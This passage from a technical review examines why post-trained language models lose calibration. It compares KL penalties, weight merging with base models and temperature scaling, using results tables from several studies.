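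The results for language models are less clear. The anchor was either the pretrained model or a checkpoint only 5 to 15 steps into fine-tuning, depending on the model and the exam. For Llama-3-8B on both ARC exams, the best anchor was the pretrained model itself, so it had calibration worth keeping. But the model lost that calibration while training on the same exam the researchers then tested it on, which again points to overfitting. The researchers also fine-tuned on ARC-Easy and tested on CommonsenseQA, where the full method lowered ECE from 25.4% to 12.5% and accuracy rose by a point. Forgetting might explain part of the 25.4% error, but so might the tendency toward certainty that He and colleagues found after training on answer letters.

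Part of the benefit may come from softer targets. The anchor gives the early model 9% to 23% of the weight in the blend, whereas the label smoothing it was compared with spread only 5% over the options. That smoothing halved ECE on SciQ, to 3.2%, but lowered it only to 15.2% on ARC-Challenge. The early model's probabilities probably carry information about which questions are doubtful, but a fair test would give both methods the same weight.

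### Penalties that retain old skills

Most recent work on KL penalties aims to preserve skills and does not measure calibration. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general chat, with different penalties in the second stage. In the table, 100 for mathematics means the model kept its full score, and 0 means it did as badly as with no penalty. For chat, 100 means the model improved as much as it did with no penalty.

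| Model | Reverse KL, mathematics / chat | Forward KL, mathematics / chat | CoKL, mathematics / chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68 / 85 | 71 / 93 | 72 / 101 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26 / 102 | 73 / 98 | 75 / 101 |
| Qwen3-4B | −340 / 78 | 45 / 102 | 46 / 104 |

Forward KL retained more than reverse KL in every model. The −340 probably looks worse than it is, because small differences produce large scores when the unpenalised model forgot little. The advantage of forward KL is compatible with the finding that SFT, which minimises a forward KL, causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning, because the two forward divergences are averaged over different data. SFT averages over the new data and so protects the new behaviour, while a forward penalty averages over the earlier model's answers and protects those. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) compares the penalty to continual rehearsal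 of the model's existing knowledge. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) has a matching result for SFT in a simplified model, where mixing a share λ of old samples into the training data preserves exactly a share λ of the old behaviour.

CoKL, the new method in the table, retains skills best but may do nothing for calibration. It splits the forward KL into three parts: the total probability of correct answers, the distribution among correct answers, and the distribution among wrong ones. It penalises changes only in the second. This makes sense for retaining skills, because there is no reason to preserve mistakes. But calibration requires an uncertain model to keep some probability on answers that turn out to be wrong, and CoKL does not penalise the loss of that probability. If each question has a single correct answer, as in the example of indistinguishable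 questions, there is no distribution among correct answers to preserve, so the penalty is always zero and confidence goes to 1.

Marek and colleagues came closer to measuring calibration in their base models, where they tracked cross-entropy on pretraining text, which rises when token probabilities become miscalibrated. A KL penalty on replayed text kept this cross-entropy nearly unchanged. In their post-trained Llama model they measured only accuracy, but found that ordinary next-token training on text from another model's training data increased forgetting, while a KL penalty on the same text did not. The penalty helped by keeping the model close to its earlier outputs, which next-token training does not do even though it uses a proper loss.

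Sahoo proposes replacing the penalty on distance from the earlier model with a requirement that ECE never exceed the earlier model's by more than a set tolerance. This would need labelled questions at every checkpoint, and Sahoo has not tested it. A limit on the Brier score would be safer, because a low ECE does not guarantee informative confidence.

### Equal distance, different objectives

A penalty that preserves calibration by limiting how much the model changes is consistent with both explanations. The drop in performance on the new task helps to distinguish them, but in CARE-RFT that drop depended heavily on the form of the penalty.

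A better comparison would vary the training objective while holding the KL divergence from the base model fixed. One could take a base model whose probabilities for the answer letters are well calibrated and train two copies on the same questions, one with the ordinary reward for correct answers and the other with a proper scoring rule on those probabilities. One could then adjust the KL penalty or the length of training until both copies had the same divergence. On unrelated questions, both copies should be about equally miscalibrated if divergence causes the miscalibration, but only the copy trained with the ordinary reward should be overconfident if the objective causes it.

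Researchers would have to measure KL from the earlier model on the unrelated questions as well as on the training data. Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL on the new task predicts forgetting, but *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found only a moderate correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with six runs for each model and dataset. Researchers would also have to record whether confidence rose or fell, because KL does not show this. Moving the probability of the leading answer from 0.70 to either 0.945 or 0.40 gives a reverse KL of 0.19. Random damage should raise confidence in some cases and lower it in others, whereas the reward mostly raises it.

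In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of uncertain yes-or-no outcomes, including the results of biological experiments. GRPO made the predictions overconfident, while two other reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and RLOO, gave well-calibrated ones. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, and removing that step fixed the overconfidence without any anchor to an earlier model. The two versions of GRPO are therefore a suitable pair for a trial, since running both at equal KL from the starting model would vary little except the objective. Because the predictions in those experiments are a trained skill, the runs would also need a calibration measure on which the base model did well before training, such as its token probabilities on general questions.

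## Trials of merging the base and post-trained models

Merging averages the weights of an earlier model with those of its post-trained version, so developers can try many mixtures without further training. By contrast, they have to set a KL penalty before training, and if they choose badly they have to train again.

### How averaging works

The simplest merge is linear interpolation:

merged weights = (1 − λ) × earlier weights + λ × post-trained weights

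The mixing coefficient λ runs from 0 (the earlier model) to 1 (the post-trained model). *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) used this method on image classifiers and recommends λ = 0.5 as a default, because using the best coefficient instead raised average accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points.

Spherical interpolation follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. If Ω is the angle between them, then

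merged weights = [sin((1 − λ)Ω) × earlier weights + sin(λΩ) × post-trained weights] ÷ sin Ω

A straight-line average of two vectors that point in different directions is shorter than either vector. Interpolating along the arc avoids this shortening, but the two methods give nearly the same result when Ω, the angle between the vectors, is small.

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually fails, even if both networks work well. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x. Swapping the two units leaves the output unchanged, but averaging the original weights with the swapped ones makes every weight zero, so the output is always zero. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes the same problem in large networks, where the loss often rises steeply halfway between two models.

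Models that share their early training often have low loss all along the straight line between their weights, a property called linear mode connectivity. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that fine-tuning typically changes the weights only slightly, so the model stays in the same low-loss region. In the small network, fine-tuning would adjust the two units without swapping them. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) cautions that a shared history makes merging more promising but does not guarantee it is safe.

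### Averaging the models before and after RLHF

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, treated the loss of accuracy after RLHF as catastrophic forgetting. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations and then trained it towards human preferences. In each round, the model wrote 32 responses to every prompt, and they fine-tuned it on the response with the highest reward. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got worse, while scores on common-sense questions rose and then fell.

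Lin and colleagues compared averaging with early stopping, two penalties on weight changes, LoRA, distillation from the earlier model and a moving average of the weights. At a given reward, averaging kept more of the old abilities than nearly all the other methods. In a separate reinforcement learning run, it also gave a better trade-off between reward and old abilities than KL penalties of three strengths. Replay beat averaging only on reading comprehension, even with four times as much pretraining text as preference data. Lin and colleagues suggest that this sample, still well under 1% of the pretraining data, includes too little text covering some abilities.

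Averaging only the lowest third of the layers raised both the reward and the scores on the old tasks. This result led to a version with a separate averaging coefficient for each third. On Zephyr-7B-β, a preference-trained Mistral model, that version raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3% and the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9.

These results are more favourable than those of Harmon and colleagues, who found that merging did not reliably reduce forgetting. The favourable results also cover only part of post-training, because the earlier model in the average had already been through SFT. Lin and colleagues did not measure calibration, so an averaged model that kept its translation ability could still have been overconfident.

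### The curve from base to assistant

Hu and colleagues found that all seven of their model pairs became less calibrated after post-training. They then merged post-trained models with their base versions, using Llama-3.1-8B and models from the Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 families. They varied λ in steps of 0.1 and mostly used spherical interpolation. The table shows results for Gemma-3-12B, from base model to assistant. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as a minimum length, and a higher ToxiGen score means less toxic output.

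| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | Hard MATH problems | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 16.3% | 43.2 |
| 0.1 | 43.2% | 0.079 | 20.9% | 23.8% | 43.2 |
| 0.3 | 44.1% | 0.173 | 35.5% | 32.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.352 | 55.5% | 48.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 55.1% | 58.2 |
| 1 (post-trained) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 86.4 |

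On MMLU-Pro, an equal mixture of the base and post-trained models is more accurate than either and has half the calibration error of the post-trained model. Hu and colleagues call such mixtures "Pareto-superior", but this holds only within a single exam. The same mixture loses about 30 points on IFEval and 13 on mathematics. At λ = 0.9, the merged model keeps nearly all of both scores, but its calibration error falls by only a fifth.

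The merging method made little difference. At λ = 0.5, linear interpolation gave an accuracy of 44.0% and an ECE of 0.266, almost the same as spherical interpolation. A more complex method, designed to reduce interference between the models, produced a similar curve.

The next table shows the results of an equal mixture for each model. The middle column gives the share of the post-training rise in ECE that merging removed, and the last gives the share of the IFEval gain that remained. Both are calculated from the paper's figures.

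| Model | MMLU-Pro accuracy against the better parent | Rise in ECE removed | IFEval gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.8 points | 60% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-12B | +1.7 | 53% | 49% |
| Gemma-3-27B | +2.5 | 59% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.3 | 79% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +3.6 | 82% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.9 | 78% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.2 | all | 24% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that merging works better in larger models, but their results only partly support this. They report accuracy gains of more than four points for the two largest Gemma models, measured against the post-trained model, which was less accurate than the base model. Compared with the base model, the best mixtures gain 1.9 and 2.5 points. Accuracy gains grow with size in the Gemma family, but in the Qwen family the 3B model gains most. The share of calibration recovered shows no clear trend with size in either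 family.

### The last tenth of the path

The Llama results look best. At λ = 0.9, the merged model scored 51.0% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, with an ECE of 0.074, compared with 50.7% and 0.198 for the post-trained model. At λ = 0.7, it scored 33.0% on GPQA with an ECE of 0.065, compared with 29.1% and 0.320.

Nearly all of the change in calibration happens in the last step, from λ = 0.9 to the post-trained model. On GPQA, ECE stays between 0.059 and 0.080 for every mixture from λ = 0.1 to 0.9, then jumps to 0.320 in the post-trained model. IFEval rises from 39.2% to 73.0% in the same step. Mixing in 10% of the base model therefore removes almost all of the calibration loss on GPQA, but also about half of the gain in instruction following.

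Either a small change in weights or a difference in how the models were tested could have such an abrupt effect. The paper doesn't specify whether only the post-trained model received a chat template. If so, some of the apparent recovery would not come from merging. The Gemma curve is more convincing because its ECE changes fairly evenly, although its last step is also the largest.

### Diversity and toxicity

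Merging also affects how varied a model's answers are. On NoveltyBench, which tests whether a model can give several distinct and useful answers to an open-ended request, mixtures of the base and post-trained Gemma-3-12B models balanced variety and usefulness better than either model alone. The post-trained model gave repetitive answers, and the base model's answers were varied but less useful. On SimBench, where models predict how groups of people divide among the possible answers to a question, the best mixture scored 20.4, the post-trained model 18.2 and the base model 7.7.

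Hu and colleagues attribute these improvements to restored calibration. The SimBench scores only partly support this, because the base model scored far below the others even though it was the best calibrated on the exams. The mixture probably benefits both from skills added in post-training and from less extreme probabilities.

Merging brings back toxic output more readily than it restores calibration. Mixing in 10% of the base model lowers Gemma's ToxiGen score from 86.4 to 58.2 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 82.8 to 58.1. Some mixtures even do slightly worse on safety tests than their base models, although Hu and colleagues argue that no mixture is less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download. All the Qwen mixtures score below the base model's 60.3 on ToxiGen, and most mixtures of both models correctly answer a few more questions about hazardous knowledge than their base models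 do. These differences are at most 2.6 points, so they matter less than the loss of the post-trained models' safeguards.

### Merging compared with temperature

A merged model could be better calibrated because it has regained information about which answers are doubtful, or only because it is less confident about everything. For small weight changes, a network's logits vary roughly in proportion to the change, so

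merged logits ≈ (1 − λ) × base logits + λ × post-trained logits

The base model in the earlier example has confidences of 0.90 and 0.60 on two groups of questions. If post-training multiplies its logits by 2.5, an equal merge multiplies them by 1.75, which gives confidences of 0.98 and 0.67. Dividing the post-trained model's logits by a temperature of 1.43 gives the same result, so in this case merging is just an indirect way to raise the temperature.

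If post-training has instead raised both confidences to 0.99, an equal merge gives about 0.97 and 0.92. The model is still badly overconfident, but the merge puts the groups back in the right order and returns AUROC from 0.50 to 0.70, which temperature scaling cannot do. Finding out which case applies would require comparing the AUROC of the merged and post-trained models, or their Brier scores after adjusting both to the same ECE.

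Hu and colleagues report neither AUROC nor Brier scores, and they did not run temperature scaling. They object that it cannot raise accuracy, needs labelled questions and does not improve open-ended answers. The merged models did choose better answers than either parent on several exams, so merging does more than change the temperature, but this does not show that their confidence became more informative. If the models were overconfident throughout, the gain in accuracy explains only about 0.04 of the 0.27 fall in ECE for Gemma-3-12B at λ = 0.5, and lower confidence explains the rest. Temperature scaling also no longer always needs labelled questions, since DACA fits a temperature with the base model instead.

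The base model also influences a merge less than one would expect from λ. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) found that an overconfident fine-tuned image classifier dominates the average even when it is wrong. If the base model gives A 70% and the post-trained model gives B 99%, an equal merge gives B about 87% under the formula for merged logits. Scaling down the fine-tuned model before averaging improved the merged classifier considerably, so scaling and merging may work better together.

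A temperature cannot undo everything that post-training changes. *Less Loss, Fixed Weights* (2026) corrected post-trained models with one temperature and a fixed adjustment for each token, then measured how much of the rise in cross-entropy over the base model this removed. The correction removed 36% of the rise for OLMo-2 7B, 29% for Qwen2.5 7B and less than 6% for two smaller models. It worked better after DPO than after SFT in both OLMo-2 sizes, which fits earlier evidence that DPO mainly stretches confidence. Merging could in principle recover some of the remainder, but much of it may come from changes in style or knowledge that have little to do with confidence in answers.

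### Later tests of ranking and diversity

In *EpiCaR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) measured ranking as well as ECE in merged models. They trained six Llama-3 and Qwen3 models on mathematics for three rounds with STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions. They then merged each trained model with its starting version. They measured confidence by asking the model whether its answer was correct and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". In every model except Qwen3-4B, STaR changed ECE by less than 0.025, so there was almost no calibration loss for merging to repair.

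| λ | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 40.7% | 0.093 | 0.676 | 0.232 |
| 0.4 | 41.6% | 0.143 | 0.746 | 0.235 |
| 0.8 | 42.6% | 0.240 | 0.784 | 0.263 |
| 1 (after STaR) | 43.2% | 0.273 | 0.765 | 0.283 |

STaR made this model overconfident but improved its ranking, so there was no loss in ranking for the merge to reverse. The mixture at λ = 0.8 ranked answers slightly better than either parent. At λ = 0.4, the mixture had about half the ECE of the STaR model but lost part of the gain in ranking. After temperature scaling, the STaR model had an ECE of 0.154 and the λ = 0.8 mixture 0.168, so merging did not improve calibration beyond what temperature scaling alone achieved.

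This result comes from one model after a mild form of training, and Yeom and colleagues measured the model's judgement of its own answer instead of the probability of the answer. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for released base models and assistants, where the loss of calibration is much larger.

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, directly compared weight averaging with temperature, though they measured diversity instead of calibration. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on school mathematics for ten passes through the data, then averaged the weights from the first pass with those from later passes. As training continued without averaging, the model solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer when given many attempts, because it increasingly repeated the same answer. For example, suppose two models each solve, on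 average, one of two problems on the first attempt. A model with an even chance on each problem solves 94% of them within four attempts on average, while a model that always solves one and never the other still solves 50%.

On long solutions, averaging improved results both on the first attempt and over many attempts, while raising the temperature helped over many attempts but made the first attempt worse. Part of the reason may be that a higher temperature makes random errors more likely at every token, which matters over a chain of calculations but not for a one-letter answer. The comparison may therefore have little relevance to Hu and colleagues' exams.

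Dang and colleagues' result also weakens the case that successful merging is evidence of forgetting. Both checkpoints came from the same run on the same data, so diversity was lost through overfitting to the new task, yet averaging the weights restored it. Merging moves the weights back towards an earlier state, so it can undo a change whether forgetting, overfitting or a reward caused it.

Merging weakens all the changes from post-training at once, including those that have nothing to do with confidence. This also makes it hard to tell why scores on IFEval and mathematics fell. Overconfidence may be part of what makes a good assistant, as the objective explanation would allow, or merging may have weakened other changes that those tasks depend on. Xiao and colleagues' fine-tuned models became much better calibrated with little change in their performance as assistants, so the trade-off in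 merging is at least partly a limitation of the method.

### What a developer needs

Merging takes little computation, and Hu and colleagues note that it does not require a graphics processor. But it requires the weights of both models, so outsiders cannot merge a model that a company offers only through an interface. Fitting a temperature requires only output probabilities, so Luo and colleagues could do it for GPT-4o.

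A developer also has to test each mixture on everything the assistant is supposed to do, since a coefficient that works well on a knowledge exam can ruin instruction following. Extrapolating past the post-trained model does not help. At λ = 2, Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell to 11.6% and its ECE rose to 0.672.
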